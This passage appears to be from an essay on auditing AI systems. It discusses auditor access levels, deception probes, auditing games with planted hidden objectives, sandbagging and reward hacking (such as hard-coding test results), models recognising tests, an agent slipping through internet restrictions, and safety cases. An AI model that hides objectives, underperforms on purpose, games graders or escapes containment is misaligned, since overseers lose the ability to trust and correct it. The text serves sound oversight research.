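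The extra transcripts more than make up for the missing layer with Mistral and just make up for it with Gemma, but they don't make up for it with Qwen. An auditor couldn't have known this beforehand, so a rule about how many transcripts can replace a layer could badly mislead auditors of one model if it was based on another.

In the manipulation task, auditors with the lowest level of access see only the system's predictions. Collecting more predictions can't make up for this limited access, because a prediction alone reveals nothing about the input that produced it.

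The exchange also failed when the type of lie changed. The researchers tested the probes trained on instructed deception on three other kinds of lie: denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer for such a user, and giving a false self-description. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data lowered the scores of probes with access to hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which the new settings mostly lacked. For an auditor, the 0.99 is weak evidence that the probes would catch a model that lies on its own initiative.

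These results come from modest experiments. In the first two tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on synthetic data. The third used open-weight language models of at most 72 billion parameters, tested on one benchmark. The researchers used access to activations only, so the study doesn't show what access to fine-tuning, training data or internal documents would add. Other methods might do better with the same resources. The researchers also needed to know the right answers in advance to train the probes, so an auditor who wants a lie detector for a new model must first find or produce examples that are known to be lies.

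### Auditing games

Another way to measure auditing methods is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw as a *reward-hacking* objective, meaning that the model aimed for high scores from whatever was grading it, even where that differed from doing the job well. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only query the model through an API did not, while a team with the weights and the training data did.

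This is good evidence that deep access can matter, but it concerns one model and four teams. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model and how much from reading its training data. An auditor who finds training documents about gaming a grading system may hardly need to examine the model's activations.

In a later game, Taylor, Black and colleagues hid models that underperformed on purpose among the ones auditors examined. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the game gave no detection rate, because it used ten test models and a single team of auditors, who could not play again once they knew the answers. The paper also cautions that a method may look good when researchers already know which models are underperforming, but still fail when used by a team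 that doesn't.

AuditBench avoids the problem of repetition by using an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either examples of it or documents describing it, and combined each with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

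With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools turned out to be three black-box ones:

- *text completion*, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format (58.0%);
- *user sampling*, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%);
- *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply (51.6%).

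The tools worked this well only when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for them. Without that help, the agent did no better with the tools than with chat. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But with user sampling, where the model writes the user's side of the conversation, it repeatedly produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

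The white-box tools had mixed results. On the easiest quarter of the models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders, for example, helped the agent detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat, though prefilling with varied inputs helped it do so in 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat. A tool meant to make the models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

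On the hardest quarter of the models, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether the next frontier model with a real hidden flaw would be more like the easy models or the hard ones. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent or a human team might have used the same tools better.

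### Is black-box access enough?

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had worked with black-box access and limited documentation. In a paper published that month, Casper and colleagues argued that this was inadequate for five reasons. A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from a sample. Outsiders can't study its parts separately. The results depend on which questions the auditor asks. Black-box explanations of a model's behaviour are often unreliable. The findings also give developers little help in fixing problems.

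O'Neil rejected all five within weeks. She thinks auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out why. If a system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons. She adds that auditors who were also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. Both sides had a stake in the debate, since her company carries out black-box audits and three of Casper's co-authors worked at the evaluator Apollo Research.

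*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. This access gives evidence about the actual system, lets the auditor look for harms in advance, and allows one standard procedure for many different models. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the developer gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and the model doesn't behave differently under test.

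The later experiments suggest that O'Neil is right about the kind of audit she does, since access to internals added almost nothing to tests for a fairness gap. Her argument is much less convincing when the auditor suspects deception. A probe with access only to predictions could not detect careful cheating, and black-box access was not enough in either of the human auditing games. Her division of labour is also a problem for rare or future harms. The reason a model passes a thousand tests is the best clue to what it will do in the next situation, so the auditor can't leave the "why" to someone else.

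AuditBench complicates Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, since black-box tools did better than white-box ones in its tests. But those black-box tools required writing the start of the model's reply or having it continue raw text, which a chat window doesn't allow. The benchmark also left out two of the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues value most, gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning by the auditor. Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. So black-box access looks insufficient for finding hidden flaws, as they argued, but there is less evidence that current tools for reading a model's internals would find the flaws that black-box tools miss.

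### Why developers refuse access, and what can be done about it

Developers give three main reasons for limiting access: training methods and model designs are trade secrets, the records may contain customers' private data, and each additional person or computer with access to the weights creates another way someone could steal them. Casper and colleagues also report that Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as studying its inputs and outputs.

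The worries are reasonable, but black-box access carries risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. Developers accept these risks from millions of customers, and how much an auditor's access would add to them depends on the arrangement.

With remote access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets the auditor run almost any analysis on them through a special interface. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box* access. It allows gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of activations, and it directly addresses theft because the auditor doesn't receive a copy of the weights. The auditor must still trust that the interface connects to the right model and returns true results. The manipulation experiment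 suggests a partial remedy, which is to check that activations are consistent across several layers and many queries, since consistent fake activations are harder to produce than a changed answer.

A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind test protects the auditor's private questions as well as the developer's secrets. It is better suited to tests that both sides can agree on as code beforehand than to investigations, where each step depends on what the auditor found in the last one.

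In on-site work, the auditor reads documents, examines logs and questions staff at the company's offices, using the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving only part of the audit team access to the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already handle secrets this way. On-site work is flexible, but it takes up the time of scarce experts, and outsiders cannot check what the auditor saw.

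*AI-made summaries.* Brundage and colleagues also propose that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and report on it to the auditor. This might be the only practical way to search millions of customer conversations without exposing them. The auditor would need evidence that the AI system doesn't leave out incriminating material, particularly if it is one of the developer's own models.

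Developers and auditors can also negotiate how much to reveal. In the lie-detection task, activations from the hidden layer nearest the output gave nearly all the benefit of full access, so a developer might release only those and keep the weights private. In the manipulation task, that arrangement would have left out useful information, because the layer nearest the input also helped. An auditor therefore needs to decide what the audit should look for before agreeing to a level of access.

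## How far can tests show that a high-consequence system is safe?

Even an auditor with every kind of access can run only a limited number of tests. That is enough for most products. If a spell-checker gets one word in 10,000 wrong, someone corrects it. In a *high-consequence system*, a single failure or misuse could cause very large or irreversible harm, so the auditor also needs to know about failures too rare to turn up in testing.

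### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it, and the tests are independent random samples of that use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest rate the auditor can't rule out satisfies

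(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. If people use the system 10 million times a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor can't tell from these tests.

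| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 34 | About 295,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

One failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier tests were run on a slightly different system, so a strict auditor would start the count again from zero.

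The public would use the system 30 million times in three days. That is a good reason to release a system gradually and monitor the results when failures do little harm and are easy to notice, but gradual release is a bad way to find out whether a system can cause a catastrophe.

### A billion hours without failure

For machines that run continuously, engineers state the requirement per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted one, which is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of a civil airliner's operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating that rate takes about three billion failure-free hours by the formula above, or roughly 340,000 years for one unit.

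NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, a tester would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

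Finding and fixing bugs until a program is reliable enough would also take too long. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a curve to how quickly each improved as its programmers removed bugs, and extended it to the required reliability. They estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running.

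AI developers can get through long tests faster than aircraft makers could, because they can run as many copies of a model as their computers allow. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten units, but a million copies of a model would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the "test oracle", the person or program that judges each result, can be trusted.

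The second doubt is serious for AI. Nobody can read three billion hours of transcripts, so another model would have to do most of the judging. If the judge recognises 80% of failures, the limit rises only from 3/n to 3.75/n. But if it never recognises a particular kind of failure, no number of tests can put a limit on how often that kind happens.

Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, although other writers often credit them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, what evidence its designers make it possible to collect, and how much testing someone will pay for.

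### Evidence from outside the tests

An auditor rarely starts from complete ignorance, and a developer with a long record of reliable systems might reasonably expect some credit for it. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much, using Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed before a test with what the test showed. For an observer with no prior opinion, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will last another t hours is

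t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify an even bet on the next thousand, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting a million. An observer who expects a million hours after that test must have expected roughly a million before it, so the test contributes little to that expectation.

A record of past successes has a similar problem. If a company's method has produced n good systems out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one is good at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of a bad system is still 1 in 12, which is far too high if a bad system could be catastrophic. The formula also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and AI models don't reliably do so. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped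 the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and pressed on with tasks without asking permission.

Butler and Finelli show that the case for redundancy depends on the redundant programs failing independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system goes with the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard, so an input that one team's version gets wrong tends to trip up the others too. Testing can't easily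 rule out such shared failures, because two versions could run for 100 years without failing together and still have a joint failure rate hundreds of times higher than independence implies.

The same question applies to AI safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (which isolate a model from other computers), monitoring, and training the model to behave as intended. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful act in 1,000. If the two are independent, harm gets through once in a million tasks. But the attempts that remain after training may be especially hard to recognise as harmful. If the monitor misses one in ten of those, harm gets through once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times as often. Redundancy still helps, as it did in the software experiments, but the auditor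 can't calculate the overall risk just by multiplying rates measured separately.

An argument from design is meant to show that a failure can't happen, or can't matter. Engineers who build a bridge to hold twice its expected load have good reason to trust it under lighter loads. Software doesn't allow the same inference, because it can handle two inputs correctly and fail on a third that looks almost the same. Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof applies to a formal description, which may be wrong about the real world. For a language model, the first obstacle is writing that description, because nobody has a formal definition of "gives no serious help with an attack".

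Their more practical suggestion is to design the system so that its safety doesn't require such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, which pushed designers towards separate protection. OpenAI is doing something comparable when it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The important safety claim is then about the barrier rather than the model's behaviour. Engineers understand barriers better than model behaviour, but they still have to test them, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxing alone is not enough.

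Some safety engineers would rather not use these probabilities at all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding category while recognising that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think the numbers make it easy for people to deceive themselves, while others defend certifying systems on good practice alone because proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They count it as a benefit when a calculation shows, before a system goes into use, that there is little ground for confidence. That seems right, provided the auditor publishes the assumptions with the result.

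### Why the limit is weaker for AI

The formula assumes that the auditor draws tests at random from real use, that nobody is trying to make the system fail, and that the system stays the same. In AI audits, all three assumptions are usually false.

Before release, auditors have no real use to draw test cases from. Suppose all 3,000 clean tests are in English, 5% of users write in other languages, and the system fails in one in ten of those conversations. At 10 million uses a day, that makes 50,000 daily failures, five times the supposed upper limit, and more English tests wouldn't reveal any of them. Test cases also tend to resemble one another. If a program produced the 3,000 by rewording 30 questions, the auditor may have something closer to 30 independent tests, which can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

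Even many short tests also reveal little about how a model will behave hours into a task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

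The average failure rate doesn't describe the risk from adversaries. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user will almost never hit one by accident. But an attacker who can try a million varied prompts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse or share it. The risk depends on how much effort it takes to find a failure, so a useful red-teaming report includes the time, skill and access the team had.

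The system also changes after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that configuration drift can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can make software worse, by any amount, and that the only apparent way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired version for a long time. A developer who patches a model every two weeks never gets a long record of use for any one version.

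### A failed attempt only sets a lower bound

The limit discussed so far concerns how often a system fails. Many frontier tests instead check whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Drawing out what a model can do is called *elicitation*, and a poor score on these tests is even weaker evidence of safety.

If testers get a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, it can do at least 40% of them under those conditions. Someone with better tools, clearer instructions or more patience might get 60%. Patience alone can make a large difference, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

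The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything from a model that internet users eventually will. Developers therefore need to leave a margin. If a model becomes unacceptable at 60% on some test, the company should act well before its own testers reach that score. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and an auditor can reasonably ask for the evidence behind it, such as how much scores on earlier models rose after release.

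A model's test score can depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third scoring method gave 71 hours.

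Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves five honestly, fails three and gets a passing score on two by exploiting a fault in the grading. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, about 63% if the auditor discards those two attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Near the top of the range, where there are few tasks, differences like these can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

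None of the scoring rules is simply correct. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not consider its June figures robust. In an audit against a threshold of, say, 40 hours, the choice of rule would determine whether the model passed, so the criteria need to specify the rule before anyone sees the results. The cheating is also a finding, which a single score would not show.

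### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This is harmless if the model still behaves as it always does, but it can make test results misleading if the model changes its behaviour. A model might act more carefully in tests than in use, which would lead the auditor to underestimate how often it misbehaves. It might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which would lead the auditor to underestimate what it can do.

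A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and assume the worst, which is that it never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, so the upper limit becomes about

3 / (n(1 − r)).

If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to one in 100, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Even these limits are optimistic, because the scenarios a model fails to recognise may be the mundane ones, where serious misbehaviour was unlikely anyway.

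The auditor therefore needs a measured value of r. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which work must stop. The article gives no figure for how often OpenAI's own models recognise tests. In Apollo's experiment with OpenAI checkpoints, the later checkpoint sided with an automated grader more often than the earlier one. This suggests that training can change a related tendency, but deference to a grader can't be used as a measure of r.

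A measured rate of test recognition would also be a lower bound, because researchers can count the times a model writes that it appears to be in a test, but the model might recognise other tests without writing so. Auditors can make tests more realistic, compare results with logs of ordinary use, or use white-box methods to look for signs of recognition in the model's internals. Each of these makes test results a better guide to how the model behaves in use, but none shows that it behaves the same way in both.

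### Making the argument explicit: the safety case

If tests alone can't establish that a system is safe, the developer needs an argument for its safety that combines tests with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

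The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. For an imaginary training run in which AI agents learn by attempting computer tasks, the main claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. The case for it might look like this.

| Claim | Developer's evidence | Where an auditor can attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward harmful behaviour | Staff reviewed a sample of the tasks and the programs that grade them | The sample may have missed the tasks that reward cheating |
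| Agents cannot reach the internet | A network diagram; a month of attempts to break out, all unsuccessful | The diagram may omit a route; a stronger agent later in the run may succeed |
| A monitor will catch a harmful act in time for staff to stop it | The monitor caught 98 of 100 planted incidents | Planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones; staff may respond too slowly |
| Serious harm requires all three protections to fail at once | The protections work in different ways | One cause, such as a compromised server, could defeat two of them |

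The auditor can challenge the evidence, the step from evidence to claim, or the list of claims itself. The third row illustrates the first two kinds of challenge. Even if the planted incidents were perfectly realistic, missing two out of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as about 6%. And if an agent can do the damage in 30 seconds and staff take ten minutes to respond, even a perfect monitor doesn't support the claim, because staff would respond too late to prevent the damage.

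The second row has a real example. According to Mowshowitz, an agent in training at OpenAI got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September 2026 and queried a public chatbot. One such event refutes the claim that "agents cannot reach the internet", however many earlier attempts had failed. The developer can repair the gap, but should also withdraw the reasoning that made the claim seem well supported.

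Omissions are harder to see. The table doesn't cover theft of the model's weights or what happens when staff start using the finished model. An auditor who checks only the stated claims could approve every row and miss the largest risk. One of the claims that Apollo is to check at OpenAI is that strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion. This could be true even if the models are still capable of such attempts in circumstances nobody tested. A safety case that relied on this claim would need a further argument to cover those circumstances.

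### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.) OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

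OpenAI's training safety guidelines call for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the resulting safety case is reviewed. Someone from another team writes a report that looks for weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could undermine the case, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

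The pause rule may be the most useful part for an auditor, because it requires the company to decide in advance which discoveries would count against its argument. However, the critic and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and according to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today" but wasn't sure it would be enough.

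In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company should have to prove its safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

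Someone then has to determine when a model is about to cross the level. OpenAI favours combining *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without appearing to approach the level. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

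### Objections to safety cases

One objection to safety cases is that developers write them hoping for a particular answer. A skilled team can make a weak system look safe by choosing convenient claims and leaving out awkward ones. OpenAI's requirement for a written critique partly addresses this problem, and an outside auditor who can add missing claims addresses it better. Neither helps much if the critic has only a few days before launch.

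A more technical worry is that the statistical problem recurs in each row of the table, because each row rests on tests that can only show a failure rate to be below some limit. Defenders can reply that testing the protections separately takes less evidence than testing the whole system. Showing that each of three protections fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 tests per protection without a failure, whereas showing directly that harm occurs less than once in a billion times takes three billion. This advantage is real, but it depends on the last row. If the protections tend to fail together, the advantage disappears, and showing that they don't could take as much testing as the original problem.

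There is also no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence. A clean test, a network diagram and a good staff interview are each informative, but people usually combine them informally. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence rigorously would support somewhat stronger claims than any single source, but not claims of the highest levels of reliability. A safety case could obscure this limit by presenting several weak reasons as if they made one strong one. Asking developers to state how confident they are in each claim, and what would change their confidence, makes the weakness easier to see.

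A complex system can turn out to be extremely reliable even if nobody could prove it beforehand. Before a large outage in January 1990, America's Bell telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. But engineers learned this by operating a great many switches, and each failure disrupted only some telephone calls. Nobody can collect evidence that way when the first failure might be a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices then: deploying the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, not deploying it, or accepting a less stringent requirement, at least at first. They regard setting that weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not present as a technical finding.

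## If a system meets the standard, should it exist?

Even if an auditor had unlimited access and the system passed every test, someone would still have to decide whether the system should exist. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire in the form of an academic paper, separates that question from whether a system meets the standard. In it, an imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm searches social media and phone data for people with few social ties, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The company asks researchers to improve the algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, and gives them full access to its developers and senior managers.

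The researchers test the algorithm on 900 photographs. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender (not transgender) men, but 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all 30 groups are then between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men hasn't changed, so the algorithm has become fairer only by selecting more of everyone else. If the groups were the same size, the share of people selected would have risen from about 9% to about 50%.

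For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the company offers the relatives a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and the company promises not to sue outsiders who audit its software. Near the end, the paper admits that some readers may think the real problem is that "they're making people into sausage".

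One counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to show that a system can do well on all three principles and still be monstrous, but it isn't evidence of how often real auditors overlook something like this. Killing people is illegal, so the system would have failed an audit against criminal law at once. The fault was in the choice of criteria, which more access or independence for the auditor would not have corrected.

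A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), assigns the selection to language models that can follow the values of many societies. Some societies would choose the elderly, and others might choose women or immigrants. Consulting more people about whom to select doesn't make the selection acceptable.

### The argument, premise by premise

Behind the satire is a short argument:

1. An audit compares a system with criteria and reports how far the system meets them.
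2. Most criteria say how to build or run a system, and take for granted that someone may do so.
3. Whether a system should exist depends on its purpose, benefits, harms and alternatives.
4. Therefore, passing an audit against such criteria does not justify the system.

Premise 1 is just the definition of an audit. An auditor may mention a worry outside the criteria, but it doesn't affect the verdict.

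Premise 2 fits most of the criteria discussed so far. Neither the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Illinois law on auditing safety frameworks addresses whether a company should build a more powerful model. Researchers can overlook this kind of question too. In *What I Won't Build*, a keynote talk to language-technology researchers, Tatman (2020) said she had started out wanting the technology to work equally well for everyone, but had come to think that reducing differences in accuracy between groups mattered less than asking whether to build a system at all. Premise 2 covers only most criteria, however, and the exceptions are important.

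Someone who believes in free markets might reject premise 3 because they think a legal product needs no justification beyond customers' willingness to buy it. That objection is reasonable for a spell-checker, but much less convincing when a product mainly affects people who aren't its customers. A welfare applicant doesn't choose the city's fraud-detection software, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

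A pass can still help justify building a system, because evidence that the system is secure or accurate removes one reason not to build it. The argument is only that a pass is not enough by itself.

### Predictions that don't deliver what developers promise

Few real systems have a purpose as bad as mulching. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises a common kind of software whose purpose usually sounds sensible. It defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A program that applies fixed rules for benefits doesn't count, because it doesn't make predictions.

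Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. Developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but the researchers identified seven flaws that undermine those promises.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | A good prediction can lead to a useless or harmful decision | Extra support won't keep a student who is leaving because she is moving to another city |
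| Wrong target | Developers predict what they can measure, which may not be what matters | Court tools predict arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes |
| Shift in population | The people in the training data differ from those the tool judges | Some places using one court tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
| Limits to prediction | Much of a person's future depends on chance or on facts nobody recorded | A simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 |
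| Unequal performance | A tool that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another | See the calculation below |
| Little chance to appeal | Proper explanations and appeals use up the savings from automation | Defendants could not correct the information COMPAS used about them |
| Gaming | People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement |

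The fifth flaw is partly arithmetic. Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. In both groups the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). Unless a tool predicts perfectly, it can't have all three of these rates equal across groups that reoffend at different rates. An auditor can calculate each rate, but someone else has to decide which ones should be equal.

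Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight tools, but the evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a tool for assessing life-insurance risk, it consists entirely of research on similar tools or the authors' own analysis. They also drew up the list of flaws while choosing the cases, so finding the flaws in those cases is not an independent test. A better reason to expect the flaws in other tools is that each arises from a step every developer of such a tool has to take, such as choosing what to predict.

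People who favour these tools point out that human judges are also inconsistent and biased, and that some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a good prediction. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case as simple as the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, whereas setting a high bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. On the comparison with people, they cite research in which volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately and fairly as COMPAS. Still, a poor tool could be better than the alternative in some places, and an audit of the tool alone wouldn't reveal this.

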